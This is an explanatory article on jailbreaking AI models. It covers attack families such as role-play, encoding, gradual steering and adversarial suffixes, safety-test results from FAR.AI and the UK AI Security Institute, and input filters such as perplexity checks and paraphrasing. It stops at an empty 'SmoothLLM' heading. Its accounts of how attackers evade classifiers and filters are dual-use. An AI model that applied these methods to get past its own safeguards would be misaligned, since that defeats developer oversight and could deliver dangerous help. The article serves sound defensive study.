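# Jailbreaks of AI models: whether they can be eliminated, and how input filters and monitors reduce them

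## What a jailbreak is and why safety training alone does not stop it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that it gives help its developer meant to block. These models learn from very large collections of text, and one that can explain chemistry to a student also holds knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore train models to decline certain requests, and they add filters, monitors, access rules and enforcement against accounts that break the rules.

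Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022, and developers have been patching them ever since. Jailbreaks have become more dangerous as models have become more capable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5, the version sold to the public, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so a jailbreak that defeated those safeguards could give an ordinary customer Mythos-level abilities.

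### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, formally defines a successful jailbreak. The attacker takes a harmful request *P* that a model *M* would normally refuse and turns it into a different prompt, *Q = T(P)*. The model returns an answer, *R = M(Q)*, and the jailbreak succeeds if *R* fulfils *P*. The test compares the answer with *P* rather than *Q* because the altered prompt may look nothing like the original request.

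An attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer, can overstate how much real help an attacker got, because the successes may include inaccurate answers. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), for example, counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, though it notes that the answers often looked informative and accurate.

Prompt injection is a separate problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* defines it as hiding malicious instructions in content that a model processes. That content might be a web page the model reads for an innocent user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that family of models, includes separate tests for each. The research literature does not always distinguish them. For example, *Jailbreaking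 and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists prompt injection among the strategies for jailbreaking.

Retraining also falls outside the definition. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can train it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that training on a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs is sometimes enough to undo refusal training. This needs no clever prompt, and the developer's filters and monitors do not apply because the model runs on the attacker's own machine.

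### How refusal training works

In pretraining, the first and longest round of training, a model learns only to continue text. It gains broad abilities but no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it further, and this later stage includes refusal training.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three methods of safety training, which developers usually combine. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals of dangerous requests, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and choose the better one. Developers turn these choices into a score and train the model towards answers that score well. In the third method, an AI system does much of the judging by grading answers against written principles.

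According to the Forum, current methods change a model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying capabilities as they were. Information about dangerous chemistry, for example, remains in the model, which has learned to refuse requests that resemble the ones in training. Developers cannot solve this simply by training for more refusal, because the model then starts to decline legitimate requests such as medical questions.

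### Two causes of failure

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, leading models in spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards) and labelled the answers by hand. They proposed two explanations for their results.

Wei and colleagues call the first reason "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. An attacker may add innocent-looking demands about how the answer should be phrased, and a model that follows them is less able to refuse. Once an answer has begun in a cooperative tone, a sudden refusal is unlikely because such reversals are rare in the model's training text. To check this, Wei and colleagues reversed the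 demands in one such attack so that they no longer discouraged refusal. The attack's success on GPT-4 fell from eight of 32 requests to none. The sample is small, but the result matches the explanation's prediction.

The conflict is built into the quantity that training maximises. In the recipe for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on whose method GPT-4 builds, that quantity is roughly:

*reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)*

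The reward represents human preferences, including the preference for refusals. The other two terms keep the model close to what it was before, with a strength set by the constants β and γ. Safety training therefore involves some trade-off between safety and pretraining, and Wei and colleagues argue that making the model larger will not remove it.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that it was never trained to refuse to use. One test put requests into a standard computer encoding that looks like gibberish to humans. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow them, and 91% of its answers were unclear and 3% harmful. GPT-4 is more capable and could follow them, which made it more vulnerable. It gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain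 English.

Combinations of methods worked best, with success rates reaching 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. An attacker free to try every method got a harmful answer to all 32 requests on each of the three models. The researchers then tested the three strongest methods on 317 further requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but that training did not carry over to the other methods.

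The percentages are for models more than three years old, and the strongest current systems are much harder to break. Researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies mismatched generalisation to a recent model, on the hypothesis that techniques that fail individually can succeed in combination. But the explanation itself is still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models and could confirm it only indirectly, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

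*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) provides more direct evidence from two small open-weight models in Meta's Llama family. The researchers measured how much each attention head, a small component that moves information between words, contributes to a refusal. Successful jailbreaks suppressed some of these heads, while others still responded to the harmful content. When the researchers suppressed just eight of the first group themselves, without a jailbreak, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to over 95%. In the successful jailbreaks, then, the internal signal of harm survived but no longer led to a refusal. Monitors that read a model's internal state may therefore be able to detect such attacks. But the study covered 378 successful attacks on one model and 176 on the other, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

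### The main families

Surveys divide jailbreaks in different ways, Xu and colleagues into seven types and Peng and colleagues into six. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, covers most of the families that recur:

- Role-play and reframing exploit the training to follow instructions, by presenting a forbidden request as fiction, research or teaching.
- Disguise and translation exploit the narrow coverage of safety training, by putting the request into a form that the model can read but has rarely or never learned to refuse.
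- Gradual steering exploits a model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far, moving over several turns from ordinary questions towards the harmful one.
- Long contexts full of examples exploit the ability to learn a pattern from the prompt itself, using invented exchanges in which an assistant complies.
- Machine-searched strings are sequences of characters, often meaningless to a person, that a program has found by repeated trial to make refusal less likely.
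- Splitting exploits the habit of judging one request at a time, by dividing a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

Changing the style of a request can be enough to disguise it. Researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (May 2026).

Unlike the other families of jailbreak, splitting a harmful request into parts can work without the model answering anything it should have refused. Better refusal training therefore does little to stop it, and a defender has to look across many requests. Most of the methods in the survey by Xu and colleagues need only the access that any customer has.

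### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes three grades in relation to Fable 5's classifiers, smaller models that detect harmful requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this band of requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request into that margin and usually obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic classes a technique that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 as minor, because weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that obtains a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

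The threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" is a convention. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, requires it to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum published a rating scale for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026. On that scale, a technique earns the top mark for scope only if it works, without specific redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

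Broad jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, matter most when causing harm takes many steps. Someone who wants to build a weapon or carry out a long intrusion needs a series of answers from the model, and as Anthropic pointed out in July 2026, a broader technique is more likely to work for all of them. A narrow jailbreak is enough to get a single defamatory paragraph.

Suppose a plan needs ten pieces of blocked help, and a technique has the same independent chance of obtaining each. At 50% per piece, the attacker has about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten. At 75%, FAR.AI's threshold, the chance is about 6%, and at 95% it is about 60%. Real attackers do better, because they can rephrase, retry or find a missing piece elsewhere. But they have to search again for each missing piece, and this gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

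### One request through a deployed system

OpenAI built the safeguards for GPT-5.6 around the same idea, with barriers at several points along the chain. A user might, for example, disguise a request for help with a biological weapon as role-play.

Developers can first verify who a user is and limit what each account may do. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI planned to reserve the most dangerous cyber and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for vetted organisations, which receive versions with fewer safeguards. Ordinary accounts get the version with all the safeguards.

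An input filter checks the text before the model answers. On GPT-5.6, a fast classifier scans every conversation for material about biological, chemical or cyber attacks. When the classifiers on Fable 5 block a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Wei and colleagues foresaw that a filter less capable than the model it protects may miss a disguised request that the model can read. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model.

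If the role-play gets through the filter, the model may still refuse because of its refusal training. If it begins to answer, a monitor can still interrupt it. The two larger GPT-5.6 models have an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state while it writes. The probe can pause the answer and pass it to a separate reasoning model, which releases or withholds it. Other monitors read the text of the answer.

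The last layer works after the conversation. Suspicious behaviour can trigger an automated review of the user's other conversations and then a manual review, after which the company may suspend or ban the account. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may go to law enforcement in severe cases. These reviews come too late to stop the first harmful answer but may well prevent later ones.

Companies combine their safeguards differently, but use much the same kinds. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring for Fable 5, and OpenAI described similar measures in September 2026 for its later model GPT-6 Astra. Published tests do not always cover all of these safeguards. The GPT-5.6 system card, for instance, reports a jailbreak evaluation run without the full set of production safeguards. A successful jailbreak in that evaluation reveals a gap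 in refusal training, but the filters and monitors might still have kept the answer from a real user.

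## How hard current models are to jailbreak

Some models are harder to jailbreak than others, and the difficulty also depends on the subject of the request and who is attacking. In July 2026 FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of the four leading models it tested, for less than $300 each on average, and none for the other two. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have found gaps in every leading model they tested. They broke one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, often within hours. The two groups used different attacks and had different information, so their results don't conflict.

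### Measures of robustness

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 tries has an 87% chance of at least one success. The success rate also doesn't account for how much computation an attack uses. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that this can vary by orders of magnitude between methods, and proposes counting an attack's operations instead of its queries. The industry consortium MLCommons compares a system's ordinary safety score with its score under attack, according to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. This separates the effect of the jailbreak from harmful answers the model would have given anyway.

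Other testers record how long experts need to find a working jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, uses this measure but calls it rough in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The time depends on the testers' skill, the tools they have already built and how much the developer lets them see. The advantage of testing with experts is that they can change their approach when something fails, as a determined attacker would.

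FAR.AI estimates how much money an attacker spends on queries before finding a universal jailbreak. These estimates make models easy to compare, but they leave out the attacker's working time and the cost of replacing banned accounts.

All these measures need a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. Many early tests counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, also graded how specific and convincing the answers were. By that standard, many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced vague or useless text. Some jailbreaks also seemed to make the model less capable, a loss researchers called the "jailbreak tax".

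The jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's ability when it is jailbroken, seems to have mostly disappeared in the strongest models. *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full technical report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), cites *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the tax shrinks as models improve. OpenAI measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, on a set of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found, and 83.6% without a jailbreak. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore have nearly the full ability of the model.

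### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, researchers test every model with attacks from a list prepared in advance. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they allow a fair comparison between models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attempt to get past a particular defence and usually revises it after each failure.

Tests that use a fixed list of attacks tend to overstate a model's robustness. Developers can train against public attacks, so a model may resist the listed version of a technique but fail against a new version. Timm and colleagues rewrote published attacks because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. With a fixed list, the attacker also can't learn from a refusal.

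An attacker can need far fewer attempts if a model's responses reveal which changes bring an attack closer to success. For comparison, a four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and someone who tries 1,500 random ones has about an 86% chance of failing. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, the same person can find each digit separately and needs at most 40 tries, even though the number of working combinations is the same.

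In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 published defences, many of which had stopped almost every attack in their original tests.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's test used fixed attacks on a large scale. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting the harmful request, 21 are additions such as an invented persona, 17 change the form of the text or turn it into an image, and six are follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

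A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. The researchers sent these attacks as ordinary chat messages to the newest models of four companies, with any follow-up message written in advance. They left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses because running those on so many requests would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

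The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little or no legitimate use as worded, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

Testing every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least 12 of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack had to succeed on at least 54 of the 72 to meet FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

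| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack. Timm and colleagues link the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including the classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025. The gap between companies matters because an attacker can choose the weakest model.

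A model can also resist jailbreaks well in one domain and poorly in others. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology, where expert-guided attacks had produced ten against its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, they found about as many as before, or more.

#### How reliable the counts are

An automated grader scored each answer for how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful information it contained. An attack had to pass on all three to count as a success. To check the grader, FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

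The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If the grader's errors fell evenly across attacks, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests for its measured success rate to reach 75%. But the jailbreaks the grader missed probably do not explain the counts of zero for Anthropic and OpenAI. The hand-labelled answers included 100 from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7, and after a second review none of them counted as a jailbreak.

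Like the count by Wei and colleagues in 2023, the grading did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

#### What the dollar figures mean

The figures of $58 and $278 are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But many of these jailbreaks may be small variations on one idea, and a real attacker needs only one that works.

Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected cost for an attacker who takes the combinations one at a time. This attacker tries each on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about 100 more, enough to be fairly confident that a technique passes the 75% mark. In outline, the calculation is:

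*cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before a success × attempts per combination*

A correction raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble one another.

The price depends heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, gives an average of $24 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5. The second method gives $206, and an attacker who skips the cheap first check would pay $954. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

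### What zero successes can prove

Finding no universal jailbreak in a random sample limits how common such jailbreaks can be. Suppose that a share *p* of all the possible combinations would work. The chance that *n* independent random attacks all fail is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no success:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

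The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,500 attacks with no successes, it gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of such attacks work.

That figure is valid only if all 1,500 attacks were random draws, but the red-teamer chose 500 of them. The 1,000 random attacks alone give an upper limit of 0.3%. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even at 0.3%, about 300,000 combinations could be universal jailbreaks.

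FAR.AI also used the rule of three to get its figure of $14,200. The researchers assumed that universal jailbreaks were as common as the rule allows and calculated what it would cost to find one, which gives a lower limit on the expected cost of this search. An attacker with a better search might pay much less, and a well-funded group could afford even $14,200.

Real attackers choose their techniques deliberately. In FAR.AI's test, the red-teamer used the same 67 techniques as the program that picked at random, but 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the program's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer's experience multiplied the success rate by about 12 on Grok 4.5 and 26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

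The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found. The red-teamer's success across domains closely tracked that of the random attacks, with a correlation of 0.93. An adaptive attacker can also invent techniques outside the 67, which the sample doesn't cover.

The zeros are still good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist the kind of attack a casual user could assemble from public material, but they don't show what a skilled and patient attacker could do.

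### Expert testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has evaluated leading AI systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks and adapts its methods to each system. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which a chatbot refused direct questions about a biological weapon. The testers then used their own program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a detailed recipe.

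The same team took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. GPT-5.5 is one of the models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks.

OpenAI reported that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in the cyber domain, in every round of testing before the model's launch in July 2026. Finding one often took the testers only hours. Some of the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, searching for software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

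#### Why both results can be true

The institute could adapt its attacks, and it had far more information than FAR.AI or any customer. OpenAI let the testers read the exact wording of its safety policy and the reasoning of the model that checks suspicious conversations. They could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, so even when an attack failed, they learned which part of the defence had stopped it. An ordinary user can see that a request has failed but learns much less about why.

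OpenAI had gone even further in earlier tests of its biological safeguards, giving the institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed and switching off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

Timing and setting may also have contributed. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks the institute had reported. FAR.AI also used only chat messages, while the institute included long agent tasks, which give an attacker more places to intervene.

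GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore withstand 1,500 ready-made attacks and still fail within hours against experts who can see how its defences respond. A skilled outsider gets less feedback and risks losing accounts, so would probably need longer than the institute did, though neither test measured how much longer.

#### The trend in hours

Davies compared two models released six months apart. The institute broke the older one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

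Davies credits this improvement to deliberate investment by the companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training against jailbreaks. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were somewhat harder to break, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold increase. Some researchers had expected models to become hard to fool simply by becoming more intelligent.

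The gains were also uneven across subjects and companies. On one model, the testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A company may have concentrated its safeguards on a few dangerous subjects, which helps explain why it can report strong safeguards while users post successful jailbreaks of the same model.

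The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 do not show a further rise in hours. The tests vary in subject and level of access, however, so progress has not necessarily stopped. The testers are also improving. Davies said his team had answered every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so a constant number of hours could reflect a stronger defence.

### Models without their filters

The tests by FAR.AI and the institute measure a whole deployed system. OpenAI also tests its models without the filters and monitors. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that on a set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

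The comparison may overstate how much harder the newer model is to jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its fixed set of jailbreaks for cyber, biological and violent requests by instructing other AI models to write attacks that would get past GPT models. The older models were therefore bound to score poorly. As one precaution against overstating Astra's robustness, OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

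A refusal rate of 91.5% still leaves an attacker good odds over repeated attempts. If ten attacks each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore runs a second, adaptive test in which an attacker talks to the model over several turns and changes its strategy based on the model's answers. When the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, even though these attackers were quite different from those in its training.

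GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such improvement. Without its filters, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's adaptive test. On a separate test of severe biological requests, 94.3% of its answers were rated safe, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. Astra later reached 99.8%. OpenAI had strengthened GPT-5.6 mainly by improving the safeguards around the model, but for Astra it put more work into the model itself.

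Safeguards around a model can make jailbreaks much less effective. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one left the model's abilities almost intact when the safeguards were off, but with them on, the model solved only 10% of the CyberGym tasks. After OpenAI made further changes, it solved none. That last result covers only one known attack, and the institute found others.

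Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra with its safeguards on, looking for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden cyber or biological help without making the model less capable. They could see which stage of the defence had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own search found new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. It still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning.

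An attacker may not always need a jailbreak, even with the safeguards on. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with a set of requests it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests that got through were not all equally dangerous, as SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol.

Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, it found that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse, and he describes the problem as only partly fixed.

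## Filtering suspicious character strings

In 2023, researchers showed that a computer program can find short strings of gibberish that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. An attacker adds such a string, known as an adversarial suffix, to the end of the request. One suffix often worked with many different requests, and suffixes found on small open-weight models also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that the success rate reached 84% on GPT-3.5. The method let a program produce large numbers of jailbreaks, which people had previously mostly had to devise themselves.

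The gibberish suffixes used in 2023 jailbreaks had an obvious weakness because they looked like nothing a person would write. Within months, researchers had proposed several ways to detect or destroy them before the model answers. These defences stopped most of the suffixes, but they do little against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, which are now the more practical attack.

### How a perplexity filter works

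A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one score for a text of *N* tokens:

*PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))*

A prompt's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would choose between at each step. The simplest filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

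If the log-probabilities in fluent text average −3 per token, the text has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. A gibberish suffix that averages −9 has a perplexity of e⁹, or about 8,100, so a threshold of 1,000 separates the two. But a long, fluent prompt can hide the suffix. If 200 fluent tokens come before 20 suffix tokens, the average is (200 × −3 + 20 × −9) / 220, or about −3.55. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of only about 35 and passes the filter.

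Many filters therefore score short windows of text separately and block the prompt if any window scores too high. A ten-token window inside the suffix still scores about 8,100, however long the rest of the prompt is. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes judging each token individually while taking its neighbours into account.

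### The first tests and their false positives

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with machine-searched suffixes and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. The researchers also tested about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were common among prompts that were very short or contained code, mathematics, odd symbols, misspellings or languages other than English.

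A single typo can push a harmless sentence over a perplexity filter's threshold. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Adding one letter to the end raises the perplexity to 1,045, which would exceed a threshold of 1,000.

A filter's accuracy also depends on which model scores the text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, describes GPT-2's probability estimates as weaker and less stable outside English. A filter based on GPT-2 would therefore probably make more mistakes on prompts in other languages. A developer could switch to a more multilingual model but would have to set a new threshold, because perplexity scores from different models are not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*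 (2024) points out.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false positives by considering prompt length as well as perplexity. An attack contains a full request and a suffix, so it is fairly long, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were very short. The researchers trained a simple classifier on just these two measures, and it caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in its test set.

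Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters with five small open-weight models. They set the threshold just high enough to let through everything in a standard set of harmful requests, so that the filter would react only to the suffix. A filter that scored the whole prompt missed at most 1% of the attacks, and one that scored ten-token windows missed none.

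The filters also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions when they scored the whole prompt and 9% when they scored it in windows. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model did the scoring. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject one in ten harmless requests. They suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

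### Why fluent jailbreaks pass

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, so a perplexity filter can miss a role-play jailbreak written in ordinary, predictable sentences. Alon and Kamfonas included 23 human-written jailbreaks in their test set, and their classifier caught none of them.

An attacker can also search for strings that are both effective and fluent, but Jain and colleagues found that these two goals conflicted. The most successful variant worked about half the time on an undefended model, and the window filter still caught about two thirds of those strings. This was a good result for the filter, since the attacker knew exactly how it worked. But the researchers warned that the result depended on the weakness of the search programs available in 2023.

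Newer attacks soon got past perplexity filters with natural-looking strings, as Kumar and colleagues pointed out. By 2025, the updated version of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* described low perplexity as a constraint on attacks in practice, because many attack methods already aimed for fluent text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors and rates the perplexity filter as not robust to adaptive attacks.

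A filter of this kind can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks in ordinary language, mostly from public sources such as online forums and code repositories. They tested a perplexity filter with ten-token windows, at five thresholds, on attacks against six recent open-weight models. The filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 checks, and 346 of the attacks succeeded. The jailbreaks were at least as predictable as harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most ordinary users.

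### Rewriting the prompt

A defender can also try to disable a suffix without detecting it, by paraphrasing the prompt. A second model rewrites the user's prompt, and the main model receives only the new version. This tends to disable a gibberish suffix, because its effect depends on the exact sequence of tokens.

Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser and tested three open-weight models:

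| Model | Attack success with suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing | Without suffix or paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could not help much with Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful requests even without the suffix. Paraphrasing at best returns a model to its normal behaviour, so its protection depends on the model's refusal training. The paraphraser also sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request, which added a small benefit.

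Paraphrasing each request takes an extra call to a model and makes the answers worse. Scores on harmless instructions fell by roughly 10% to 15%. Sometimes the paraphraser answered the user's question instead of rewriting it, so the main model had nothing sensible to respond to. Quality would probably fall further when the request contains a computer program or a contract, where the exact wording matters.

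A faithful paraphrase also keeps the meaning of a fluent jailbreak, including any role-play or false justification. An attacker with full access to the paraphraser can find text that makes it reproduce the suffix. Jain and colleagues confirmed this with an open-weight paraphraser, but thought it would be much harder with a secret one.

A gentler method, retokenisation, keeps the wording but splits the text into smaller tokens than usual. On Vicuna it reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 79% to 52%, but it also raised the rate at which the model answered harmful requests that had no suffix, from 6% to 11%. This looks like the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, except that here the defence, not an attacker, put the requests into an unfamiliar form.

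The way text splits into tokens can also be a warning sign. Ordinary English words usually become one or two long tokens, while encoded or disguised text breaks into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (2025) filters disguised prompts by counting the characters per token. This takes less computation than perplexity because no model has to calculate probabilities, but it also fails to distinguish fluent jailbreaks from normal text.

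### SmoothLLM

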